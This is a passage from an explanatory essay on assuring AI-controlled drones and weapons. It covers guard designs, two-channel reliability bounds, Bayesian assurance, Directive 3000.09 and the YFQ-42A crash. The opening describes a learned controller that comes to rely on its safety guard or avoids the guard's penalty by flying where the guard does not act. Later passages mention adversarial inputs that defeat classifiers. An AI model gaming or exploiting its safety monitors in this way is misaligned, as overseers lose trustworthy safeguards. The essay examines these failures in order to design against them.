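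If the guard is active during training and its interventions carry no penalty, the controller never crosses the boundary, so nothing teaches it to avoid crossing. It may even learn to fly towards the boundary at full speed and rely on the guard to turn the drone. If it then needs the guard on every flight instead of one in 100, the drone will cross the boundary once in 10,000 flights instead of once in a million, even though the guard is as reliable as before. Sagan warned that organisations use up a safety margin by taking more risks, and a learning algorithm can do the same without anyone deciding to.

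Penalising the controller for flying too close to the limit, whether or not the guard intervenes, is safer than penalising it only when the guard intervenes. If only interventions are penalised, the controller could also avoid the penalty by flying where the guard doesn't act, such as at the low speeds where Auto GCAS stays off. Engineers should also fly the controller in simulation with the guard turned off, to see what it has learned to do by itself.

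Shield AI describes a case in which training reduced the need for protection. Safety pilots noticed that the AI closed in too aggressively when lining up a gunshot, and suggested limiting its closing speed according to its distance from the target. Engineers built this limit into the training, and the company reports that the AI was more precise and safer in the next tests.

The number of interventions in service is a useful measure for continual assurance. Auto GCAS has to record data about every activation. If a drone did the same and its guard began to act twice as often after an update, engineers would know that the new controller relied on the guard more, even if the drone had never crossed a boundary.

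### Why choosing a target is harder than avoiding the ground

Auto GCAS works well partly because the ground is an easy hazard to predict. Surveyors can map it years in advance, it doesn't move or disguise itself, and physics determines where the jet will be in the next few seconds. A guard against attacking the wrong target has few of these advantages:

| | Hitting the ground | Attacking the wrong target |
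|---|---|---|
| What the guard must know | The jet's position and motion, and the terrain | Who or what the target is, and whether it is lawful to attack |
| Where the information comes from | A map and a navigation system | Sensors, intelligence reports and judgement |
| The backup | Roll level and pull up | Hold fire |
| A needless intervention | A sudden pull-up | A missed target, which may go on to attack |
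| Checking the decision afterwards | Replay the flight against the map | Often difficult, because the evidence may be destroyed |

A weapon's backup is simpler than an aircraft's, since holding fire requires no flying skill. Deciding when to switch to the backup is difficult, because no simple program can tell a soldier from a civilian. A guard that uses a second neural network to recognise civilians needs the same kind of assurance as the network it guards. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest ways to reduce the trust placed in such networks, such as diversity and several layers of defence.

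Auto GCAS can also wait until the last moment to act, because the jet is still controllable until then. A guard on a weapon usually has to decide before launch, when the information is poorer, unless the weapon can abort its attack in flight. Holding fire can also be dangerous. When a Patriot battery at Dhahran failed to engage a Scud, the missile killed soldiers there.

Engineers can still guard the parts of the decision that, like terrain, are known in advance. A map can mark hospitals and other places that a weapon must not strike, and a simple program can block any launch at coordinates inside them. The same program can block attacks outside the permitted area or after the permission to attack expires. These checks need only a map, a clock and a reliable position, so engineers can prove them correct by the methods that HACMS used for its geofence. They would not protect an ambulance on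 the road, because the map does not show where it is.

During the infrared interceptions of April 2026, safety trips could keep the X-62A within its flight limits whatever the AI did. But checking those limits could not establish whether the warm object on the sensor was the aircraft the AI was supposed to intercept.

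## A proposal that combines all three: Bloomfield and Rushby's guarded designs

The X-62A's safety trips work without AI because conventional sensors can measure speed, height and g-force. Recognising the object on an infrared sensor is harder, and a guard that checks this decision may need AI too. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2024 paper is mainly about this difficulty. They wrote it in support of ANSR, a DARPA programme on combining neural networks with logical reasoning. Their main example is the self-driving car, and they mention autonomous weapons only briefly.

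The designs Bloomfield and Rushby recommend use all three techniques. A conventional guard backs up the AI, which is a form of heterogeneous redundancy. Formal methods support the claim that the guard never fails. Continual assurance takes the form of staged deployment, in which each period of safe use helps justify a longer one.

### Guarding the AI or trusting it

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two views of how to assure a system that contains AI. On the "dependability" view, engineers need a near-complete understanding of every critical component. They don't get that understanding from training a network, so they should trust the AI as little as possible and have conventional components check what it does. The best argument for this view is that the safety case then contains almost no claims about the AI, so engineers can retrain it freely, as the X-62A's engineers did.

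Engineers who take the "trustworthiness" view try to assure the AI itself by choosing training data carefully, testing and analysing the system, and restricting its use. The best argument for this view is that simple guards miss too much. In tests by the American Automobile Association, automatic emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but ineffective against sideways collisions at intersections. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis obstructed emergency services, which a collision detector would not prevent. A guard with better perception could also act earlier and less abruptly, but it would need machine learning.

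Bloomfield and Rushby favour the dependability view but accept that many systems need some of both. They do not think the trustworthiness view can yet support a strong safety case. Methods that guarantee robustness work only for fairly simple networks, and a robust network can still be wrong. They think most proofs about neural networks are closer to static analysis, which rules out particular kinds of fault, than to proofs of correctness.

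### Why a guard inherits errors from a shared world model

An autonomous system needs a world model, an internal picture of its surroundings built from sensor data. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore divide the system into a perception part, which builds the model, and an action part, which uses it to decide what to do.

Suppose a drone's perception network mistakes an ambulance for a missile launcher. A guard checks each attack against the rule "never fire at a medical vehicle", and engineers have proved that it applies the rule correctly. But the guard relies on the network's world model, which contains a launcher and no ambulance, so it approves the attack. Further proof or testing of the guard would not help, because the error is in the world model.

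The eight designs differ mainly in how they deal with this problem. The names in the table are descriptive labels.

| Design | What engineers add to the AI | Bloomfield and Rushby's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Unguarded | Nothing | Unassured |
| Backup guard | A conventional guard with its own simple sensing | Assured |
| Action guard | A conventional guard that uses the AI's world model | Cannot be assured |
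| Both guards | A backup guard and an action guard | Assured by the backup |
| Separate models | An action guard with a second AI-built world model | Cannot be assured |
| Combined model | Several AI perception systems that build one world model, and an action guard | Weakly assured |
| Combined model with backup | The same, plus a backup guard | Assured by the backup |
| Specialised backups | The same, with a choice of backup guards for different conditions | Assured by the backups |

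Bloomfield and Rushby favour three designs, called here "both guards", "combined model with backup" and "specialised backups", listed from least to most preferred. Each includes at least one guard that works without AI.

Bloomfield and Rushby object to separate models because the guard's model may be the wrong one when the two disagree. This matters less for a weapon that can safely hold fire whenever they do. The drone would then attack the ambulance only if both models contained the same mistake. But some scenes are hard for every network, so engineers could not say how much safer the second model had made the drone.

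The extra layers in the preferred designs are meant to reduce how often the last-resort backup has to act. Bloomfield and Rushby compare them to the limitation system in a nuclear power station. A control system runs the plant, the limitation system intervenes if the plant approaches the edge of its normal range, and a highly assured shutdown system acts as the last resort. Safety depends on the shutdown system, while the limitation system makes expensive shutdowns rarer. Similarly, a car's main AI might classify an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. A crude backup would detect an obstruction and brake hard at the last moment, but a second AI layer focused on safety could have changed lanes earlier.

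Bloomfield and Rushby suggest building one model from several perception systems by predicting what each sensor should detect next and correcting the model when the prediction is wrong. If a vehicle suddenly disappears, the large error prompts a slower reasoning process to look for an explanation, such as a lorry blocking the view. But the system can still have blind spots. If it cannot distinguish white lorries from clouds, its model contains no white lorries. It then neither predicts nor detects them, so there is no prediction error even when it is about to hit one. An enemy that camouflages its vehicles is trying to create such a blind spot.

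Simple guards are crude, but engineers can address this with backups specialised for narrow sets of conditions. Bloomfield and Rushby call these sets micro-ODDs, after the operational design domain. For example, radar with emergency braking may suit heavy traffic, while a camera that looks further ahead, with conventional software to reduce speed, may suit a motorway. Engineers must also assure the detector that chooses between the guards, but recognising a motorway is easier than recognising everything on it. *CUBICS* (2026) applies a similar idea to the learned components by estimating a separate failure probability for each kind of situation.

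### The two-channel result

Multiplying the failure rates of two ordinary components is unsafe because both tend to fail on the same hard inputs, as Knight and Leveson's experiment showed. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a case where a similar multiplication is valid.

The idea came from the Sizewell B reactor, where either of two protection systems can shut the reactor down. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults. The other is hard-wired and so much simpler that an assessor might reasonably believe its design is perfect, meaning that it will never fail however long it operates.

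Call the complex system channel A and the simple one channel B. Let p_A be A's probability of failure on demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect, so that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The argument has four steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand.
2. A perfect B never fails, so the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
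3. Assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
4. B's imperfection is a fixed fact about its design and does not vary from one demand to the next. Once p_A is known, learning that B is imperfect does not make A more likely to fail on this demand.

The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B.

If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the bound is 10^-3 × 10^-2 = 10^-5.

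The result requires assessors to be 99% confident that B works on every demand, which is a much stronger claim than that B works on 99 demands out of 100. The evidence could include a simple design, a formal specification, a proof that the code satisfies it, and tests without failure. A proof alone does not establish that B is perfect, because the specification may be wrong. A single failure in the final tests refutes the claim, and Littlewood and Rushby say that developers must then replace the whole channel.

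They consider values of p_B from 10^-2 to 10^-4 credible but admit that nobody has experience of estimating such a probability. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel, which slightly relaxes the requirement on B.

### Doubts that affect both channels

The multiplication treats p_A and p_B as known, but assessors have to estimate them, and bad news about one channel can cast doubt on the other. If A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood a safety requirement, B's developers may have misunderstood it too. The channels may also share a sensor. Littlewood and Rushby put all such doubts into one probability, C, and assume that a shared fault makes the system fail every time:

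P(system fails on a demand) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B.

They suggest 10^-5 for C, the limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for common-cause failures. Adding C doubles the result in the example to about 2 × 10^-5. It also limits the benefit of better channels. If p_A and p_B were both 10^-4, their product would be 10^-8, but the total would still be about 10^-5.

On an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005, a shared fault disabled a backup. Two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the aircraft used whichever it rated healthier. The chosen computer could not send commands to the pumps. A separate unit monitored the fuel levels, but the designers had made the warning computer ignore that unit's low-fuel alarm unless both main computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think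 the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms. The design made the alarm depend on the same faulty health assessment used to choose between the computers.

### Harm from needless interventions

A guard can also cause an accident by acting when it shouldn't. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor designed on the assumption that roll rates above 40 degrees per second were impossible had classified the data as faulty and triggered an automatic reset. The aircraft was actually rolling that fast. The monitor worked as specified, so a proof that its code met the specification would have succeeded.

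The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes had a similar cause, according to Rushby's page at SRI. An automatic system pushed the nose down when the wings met the air at too steep an angle. Boeing originally required high g-force as well, but later removed that condition. One faulty angle sensor could then trigger the system in routine flight.

Littlewood and Rushby count both kinds of error in one formula for a system with a monitor. In simplified notation:

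risk per hour ≤ c₁(m₁ + f₁p₁) + c₂(m₂ + f₂p₂).

The first part covers missed hazards. Here f₁ is the rate at which the main system creates hazards, p₁ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at catching them, m₁ is the rate of misses caused by shared parts, and c₁ is the cost of a miss. The second part covers needless interventions in the same way, except that f₂ is the rate at which an imperfect monitor would make them.

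c₂ is small for a drone that turns away from the edge of its area too early, so engineers can accept a guard that is sometimes overcautious. But when a weapon protects a barracks from missiles, wrongly holding fire may kill as many people as wrongly firing, so the guard has to be equally good at avoiding both errors.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The two-channel result depends on a probability that an assessor has to justify. Conservative Bayesian inference can combine the assessor's judgement of such a probability with test results, without assuming more than they know.

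Suppose an assessor has confidence θ that a system contains no dangerous faults. If it does contain some, it fails with an unknown probability q in each hour. After n hours without failure, the chance that it survives another m hours is

[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)^n].

In ordinary Bayesian inference, the assessor must say how plausible every value of q is, and a distribution chosen for convenience can make the answer too optimistic. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains the conservative alternative, which considers every distribution consistent with what the assessor knows and uses the one that gives the worst result.

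Here the worst case is a single intermediate value of q, because a faulty system with a large q would probably have failed in the tests, and one with a tiny q would probably survive future use as well. For 10^4 hours of testing followed by 10^5 hours of use, with θ at 95%, the worst case is a system that fails about once in 41,000 hours.

The formula then gives these lower limits on the chance of surviving without a failure:

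| Prior confidence | Any period, with no tests | The next 10^5 hours, after 10^4 hours of tests | The next 10^4 hours, after 10^4 hours of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 83% |
| 90% | 90% | 93% | 97% |
| 95% | 95% | 96% | 99% |

This is the basis of the tenfold multiplier that Bloomfield and Rushby use to explain airliner certification. The number ten is not special, and most of the confidence comes from the prior judgement. With θ at 95%, the tests reduce the worst-case chance of failure over 10^5 hours from 5% to 3.6%. If the prior judgement is too generous, the tests do little to correct it.

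### Staged deployment

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposed staged deployment for autonomous vehicles, to limit the risk of accidents while the evidence grows. Ten drones that each fly 1,000 hours without failure provide the 10^4 test hours in the table. The force could then operate 100 drones for 1,000 hours each, or 10^5 hours in total. If nothing goes wrong, that experience supports 10^6 hours, and so on.

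Starting small limits the damage if the prior confidence was misplaced, but the people near the first drones still bear that risk. That confidence must also come from a source other than the flights. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that software for autonomous vehicles cannot be expected to be fault-free, because it relies on imperfect machine learning. The conservative methods for systems that sometimes fail do not provide the same multiplier. Staged deployment therefore suits the drone's guard better than its AI.

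The flights must also be different enough from one another. The formula treats each hour as independent, but a thousand hours over the same range in the same weather may repeat much the same test. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) drops this assumption and finds that failure-free testing can eventually reduce confidence. One explanation is that a very long run of successes may suggest that the tests resemble one another rather than that the system is safe.

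The records also have to be detailed enough. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that either allows a vehicle's planned action or intervenes. In their example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed hazards. If the log records only that four decisions were wrong, even an assessor who tries to use it cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

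Even telling which interventions were needless is hard. If a car brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented an accident or may have been unnecessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, and Salako and Muhammad leave errors in that reconstruction out of their model. The same problem arises whenever a weapon's guard blocks an attack, because the possible target moves on and nobody may learn what it was. If the guard wrongly allows an attack, the evidence of the mistake may be buried in the rubble.

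### After an update or a move to a new theatre

Standard statistical methods treat the earlier record as invalid after any change to a system or its surroundings. In *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) worked out when some of that record can be carried over. Their condition, "unconditional improvement", is that the new version is very probably no less safe than the old one, however safe the old one was. Adding an independent monitor that can only stop unsafe actions meets this condition, because the new system can fail unsafely only where the old one would have too.

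Suppose engineers are 95% confident that a change is an improvement of this kind. In the worst case, even unlimited safe experience with the old version gives only 95% confidence that the new one meets its target. If the target is one failure in 10,000 demands, and the designers aimed for one in 100,000, 10,000 successful demands on the new version raise the confidence to about 98%.

The assumption that new versions are usually better than old ones is too weak. Under it, further good experience with the old version can reduce confidence in the new one, because an extremely safe version is hard to improve on.

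Retraining a network seldom counts as an unconditional improvement. When researchers retrained TaxiNet on images of an intersection, its overall success rate fell. In a guarded drone, different parts of the evidence survive different changes:

| Change | What survives | What engineers must renew |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained AI | The proof of the guard's code and tests of the guard alone | Tests of recognition, and the estimate of how often the AI needs the guard |
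| New guard software | The old record, if the change is an unconditional improvement | The proof, and some of the tests |
| New theatre | The proof of the guard's code | Maps, assumptions about wind and jamming, and failure rates measured on the old mix of situations |

All of this assumes the force knows when the AI has changed. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn that suppliers of commercial language models may update them outside the system owner's control. A force that uses such a model would have to run a fixed copy or treat each update as a new component.

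### An enemy who chooses the inputs

A probability of failure on demand describes a randomly selected demand, but an enemy doesn't select at random. Researchers have made small stickers that cause a network to misread traffic signs, and image masks that make a given classifier fail on any picture. Hard cases are numerous even without an enemy. In a set of scenarios mentioned on Rushby's SRI page, 26 cases covered half of all pedestrian accidents, while the other half required 5,287. In one San Francisco accident, a car with a human driver threw a pedestrian under a self-driving car, which dragged the victim several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any training set would have included this. An enemy can search thousands of such unusual cases for one that makes the system fail.

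If the enemy finds a disguise that fools channel A every time, p_A rises from 10^-3 to 1, and the two-channel bound rises from 10^-5 to p_B, which is 10^-2. The claim about B still holds because perfection covers every demand, including those an enemy picks.

Every drone in the fleet carries the same guard, so a 1% chance that B is imperfect means a 1% chance that the disguise might get past the guard every time, and a 99% chance that it never does. It does not mean that one attack in 100 succeeds. A long series of failed attacks would be good evidence that the guard is sound, but only against the tricks the enemy has tried.

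The enemy can also target whatever the channels share, such as satellite signals, maps or encryption keys. The 10^-5 that Littlewood and Rushby suggest for C is a judgement about engineering mistakes and doesn't include the chance that an opponent steals a key.

### The armed drone, claim by claim

If the drone from the first section used AI to plan its route and select targets, its safety case would need at least three claims. The failure rates below are invented.

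Bloomfield and Rushby give a geofenced drone as an example of a system that a conventional guard can protect. The guard needs only the drone's position, a map and a way to turn the drone back. Suppose the AI steers the drone toward the edge of its area once in 1,000 flight hours, and there is a 1% chance that the guard is imperfect. The drone then crosses the edge at most once in 10^5 hours, which is the tolerable rate used in the first section.

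This figure leaves out failures with a shared cause. If false satellite signals mislead both the AI and the guard once in 10,000 hours, the rate rises to 1.1 × 10^-4 per hour, 11 times the tolerable rate. The guard therefore needs a position source that the enemy cannot corrupt in the same way, such as an inertial sensor. This claim has strong support if the guard has such a source and monitors check limits on wind and turning distance in service.

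**The drone releases a weapon only when authorised.** Holding fire requires no flying skill, and either the AI or a guard can prevent a release, so the two-channel result applies directly. The guard checks that the authorisation is genuine and has not expired, and that the aim point lies within the permitted area. HACMS showed how to isolate such a component from the rest of the software. If the AI wrongly orders a release on one occasion in 1,000, and the guard has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the drone fires without authority on at most about two occasions in 100,000. This bound includes one in 100,000 for doubts shared by both channels.

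How much this protects people depends on what the authorisation contains. An authorisation to attack "the building at these coordinates, within the next ten minutes" gives the guard all the information it needs to check the attack. If a commander authorises attacks on "any enemy tank in this valley", the guard can check the location and the time, but only the AI can determine whether the object is an enemy tank.

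A drone that never fired would also satisfy the claim. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, argues for specifying both what a system may do and what it must be able to do, because limits alone would permit a system that refuses every useful task. The second specification might require the drone to carry out an authorised attack even after it loses its radio link. Engineers would then have to store the authorisation on board, where the commander would find it harder to cancel.

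**The drone attacks only lawful targets.** The argument is much weaker here, because no conventional sensor can tell a lawful target from an unlawful one. Any guard would have to rely on AI, with the problems described above. If the AI mistakes a protected person or vehicle for a target one time in 100, this error accounts for most of the total risk, and making the other two guards ten times better would hardly reduce that total.

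Restricting the mission can make the problem easier. Bloomfield and Rushby advise designers to choose or build environments in which perception is simple, for example by giving an automated shuttle its own track. A force could limit the drone to attacking enemy air-defence radars in an area without civilians. A conventional receiver without AI could then block any attack unless it detected the right kind of radar signal. This would prevent an attack on an ambulance that emitted no such signal. But the receiver could not detect whether the enemy had put the radar on a hospital roof, or whether civilians had entered the area.

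For other targets, the force can require a person to approve each attack. Bloomfield and Rushby note that most countries have such policies but nobody knows how well they will work in combat. They also cite AI that can identify 100 potential targets a day, compared with 50 a year for human analysts. An officer who reviewed all 100 in an eight-hour shift would have less than five minutes for each. If the officer saw only the AI's label and a picture the AI had selected, the approval would add little independent evidence.

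Without an independent check, the third claim depends on the AI's accuracy, which engineers would have to measure on realistic scenes. Even a very good result would apply only to one version of the network and one mix of scenes, and the enemy could change that mix the next day.

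## The US Air Force's uncrewed fighters and the rules for testing them

Bloomfield and Rushby's recommendations are voluntary, but American weapons must comply with Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. The US Air Force is now buying uncrewed fighters called Collaborative Combat Aircraft. One of them crashed in April 2026, and the response gives some idea of how an armed service tests such aircraft in practice.

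### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a particular model. The armed drone in the previous section would therefore be semi-autonomous if a commander sent it to attack one building, and autonomous if the commander authorised attacks on any enemy tank in a valley.

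Both kinds of weapon need "rigorous" verification of their hardware and software, followed by realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. Testers must also look for emergent behaviour, which nobody designed and which arises from how parts interact. For weapons that use AI, they must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms with new data.

The directive requires "sufficient" confidence but sets no maximum failure rate. How much confidence is sufficient depends on the consequences of an unintended engagement, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to attack. One of the Pentagon's under secretaries oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, so a weapon can't meet the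 thresholds simply by never firing.

After the first operational trials, the military must keep collecting data and must test every further change to the system to make sure that it has not degraded critical safety features. If a change creates a new operating state, testers must find out how the weapon behaves in it. If a change alters how the weapon moves between states, they may have to retest the whole system.

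Such a test might have exposed the sequence of events that, in Hawley's account, led a Patriot to fire at the Navy F/A-18 in 2003. But commanders had changed a procedure rather than the software, so a rule about changes to the system might not have prompted a test. The directive's separate, broader requirement to monitor the operational environment might have prompted one.

The rules about states are less useful for learned components, because retraining can make a network worse, as it did with TaxiNet, without creating a new state. Only the general requirement to check the safety features would apply to an update like that.

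### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Before giving the second approval, the officials must confirm that someone is monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use. They must also see evidence that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

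A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ "substantially" from those the officials approved. The directive doesn't define "substantially", so somebody has to judge whether the original approval still covers a fighter that receives new software every month. Small updates can add up to a large change without any one of them seeming substantial.

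Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review. So are autonomous weapons that defend bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they engage objects rather than people. The Patriot in automatic mode appears to fit this description. Aircraft count as objects even when people are aboard, as two were in the Tornado that a Patriot shot down. The Patriot would still need testing, but not the Pentagon's most senior review, even though it has the longest record of fatal errors of any system described here.

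The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) considers this a significant loophole, and cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. That may have changed since. The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so outsiders cannot tell how demanding the review is.

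### The three techniques in American and British rules

Only one of the three techniques is clearly mandatory under the directive:

| Technique | Status in Directive 3000.09 | Nearest provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Continual assurance | Required | Monitoring after fielding, tests of every change, and a new senior review after substantial changes |
| Heterogeneous redundancy | Not mentioned | A weapon that cannot keep an engagement within the intended time and area must end it or ask an operator, and operators must be able to deactivate functions |
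| Formal methods | Not mentioned | Verification is compulsory, but the method is left open, and officials oversee research into new methods |

The directive's omission of proofs and backups is defensible, because a rule that prescribed them for every weapon would be wasteful for some and too weak for others. But a contractor can comply without either. The directive does require a weapon to end an engagement that exceeds its limits, but the weapon can do that only if it detects the breach. The directive doesn't require a second source of position, so a weapon whose only source is wrong will continue the engagement.

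The directive also doesn't require an assurance case, which would connect the evidence in one argument. It only lists conditions for officials to verify. British defence projects must make such an argument in a safety case. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, adds requirements that apply over the whole life of an AI system, so of the three techniques, it too comes closest to continual assurance.

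Spayne and colleagues (2025) have proposed extending the Royal Navy's safety case to weapons that operate themselves. The safety case for a conventional naval weapon can rely on a trained operator to recognise an unsafe situation and hold fire, with training records as evidence. For a weapon that operates itself, the safety case has to make the same claim about software, and training records can't support it.

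### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that directed the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is the latest available.

Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the haste in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, expressing concern about any revision that "compresses test, evaluation, verification, and validation" (Gallego, 2026). According to DefenseScoop's account of the letter, he also worried that if a hastily fielded weapon killed allied troops or local civilians, the host country might close its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy would then have a reason to provoke such an accident by feeding the weapon misleading inputs, a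 risk that random testing would do little to measure.

Others are less worried. Michael Horowitz, who led the directive's 2022 update, said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the current text was written to adapt to new technology and that the military will want reliable weapons whatever the policy says. Senator Mike Rounds said any policy on AI will be out of date within six months. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions should be updated rather than replaced.

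The 2023 version of the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the earlier version didn't either. Part of the public debate still assumes that a human is required. A defence official told NOTUS, for example, that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment by choosing the area, the time and the type of target, and then let the weapon select each target itself. A safety case can count a person as a second channel if they approve each attack, but not if they only approved the mission an hour earlier.

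Congress may make some of the testing rules harder to change. According to NOTUS, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would put parts of the directive's testing regime into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) connects the bill with other changes that year, including Hegseth's January order that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models.

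### The crash of 6 April 2026

The Air Force plans a fleet of Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) that will fly alongside crewed fighters and take direction from their pilots. The two designs furthest along are the YFQ-42A from General Atomics and the YFQ-44A from Anduril. The Air Force calls them semi-autonomous, but under the directive that label depends on who selects the targets, so a drone that flies itself could be either semi-autonomous or autonomous.

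Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* explains that the aircraft have two layers of software. The mission autonomy software, which Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are developing, is the "AI pilot". It turns a human's basic directions into manoeuvres and passes commands to the flight autonomy software, which includes the autopilot and flies the aircraft.

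On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after taking off from an airport that General Atomics owns in the California desert. The aircraft was a total loss, but nobody was hurt. General Atomics attributed the crash to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft" (*YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing*, 2026), so the fault was in the conventional autopilot, not in the AI.

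General Atomics has an autopilot with close to 700,000 flights and 9.3 million hours behind it, but the company designed it for drones that stay up for a long time and don't manoeuvre hard. The YFQ-42A has a new autopilot for sharp, fighter-like turns, with only about 43 flights, according to the company's president, David Alexander (Trimble, 2026, *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*). Had all 43 gone well, they would have shown with 95% confidence only that the new autopilot fails on fewer than about one flight in 15. The old autopilot's record adds little to this evidence because the new one works differently.

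Trimble describes it as a non-linear inversion autopilot. This type contains a mathematical model of the aircraft and uses it backwards: it starts from the motion it wants and calculates which control movements would produce it. In simplified form, let f be the rate at which the nose would begin to pitch up or down with the controls centred, and g the effect of moving the controls by an amount u. The true pitching acceleration is then

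f + g × u.

If the autopilot wants an acceleration a, and its model contains an estimate f′ in place of f, it sets u = (a − f′) / g. The aircraft responds with

f + (a − f′) = a + (f − f′).

Any error in the model therefore directly causes motion that nobody commanded. The centre of gravity matters because its distance from the point where lift acts affects how strongly lift pitches the aircraft. For a 5,000-kilogram aircraft whose resistance to pitching is 20,000 kg m² (both figures invented), a 10-centimetre error in the modelled centre of gravity would cause an unwanted pitch acceleration in level flight of 5,000 × 9.81 × 0.1 / 20,000, or about 0.25 radians per second squared. Uncorrected, this would move the nose by seven degrees after one second and 28 degrees after two. An autopilot also measures the aircraft's actual motion and corrects for such errors, but it has less room to do so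 just after take-off. General Atomics has not said how large its error was or why the correction failed.

The new autopilot also enforces the aircraft's limits. Alexander said that, to protect the aircraft, engineers limit the commands the autopilot will accept and scale those limits with speed, which "gets really complicated". The autopilot should reject an AI pilot's command for a turn that would overstress the wings, so the mission software's safety depends on it. The X-62A's engineers could change their AI every day because the safety trips beneath it were more than 20 years old and a pilot was on board, neither of which is true of the YFQ-42A.

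### What might have caught the fault

The published accounts do not show whether the autopilot received the wrong weight and balance figures or miscalculated from correct ones, so it is unclear which technique would have helped.

If the figures were wrong, a second source could have revealed the error. Engineers can calculate an aircraft's weight and balance from its fuel and equipment, or measure both by weighing the aircraft on its wheels. A simple monitor could compare the calculated and measured values before take-off and keep the aircraft on the ground if they disagreed. Such a check is inexpensive, and a false alarm on the ground would do little more than delay the flight.

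If the calculation was wrong, weighing the aircraft would not have helped unless the monitor also checked the autopilot's result. A proof might have helped, because weight and centre of gravity are physical quantities that engineers can write into a formula. They could try to prove that, for every permitted loading and speed, the autopilot's calculated centre of gravity is within a stated distance of the true one. Like the bound on the Patriot's clock, this property is obvious after the accident. General Atomics has not said which properties, if any, it tried to prove.

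Of the three techniques, continual assurance is the most visible in the response to the accident. The Air Force stopped flights of the YFQ-42A, reviewed the accident with General Atomics, and allowed flights to resume on 21 May, about six weeks after the accident, once unnamed "technical authorities" had endorsed the software changes. However, continual assurance is meant to detect a false assumption before it destroys an aircraft, and these changes came only after a crash.

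### Accepting risk in testing

Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's fighter programmes, presented the crash as evidence for the Air Force's approach. In a statement quoted in Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*, he said it was right to "accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk", and that the programme was set up to learn even by "failing forward".

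There are good reasons to fly early. An uncrewed aircraft can crash in a desert without killing a pilot, so testers can try things they would never attempt in a crewed prototype. A fault that causes a crash in testing might otherwise have disabled a squadron in wartime, on its first sortie with an unusual load. Early flights also expose wrong assumptions that an analyst would share with the designer.

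But early flights mostly reveal faults that appear often. The table shows how likely a fault is to appear in 43 flights, and how often it would then appear in service if a fleet made 10,000 flights and nobody had fixed it:

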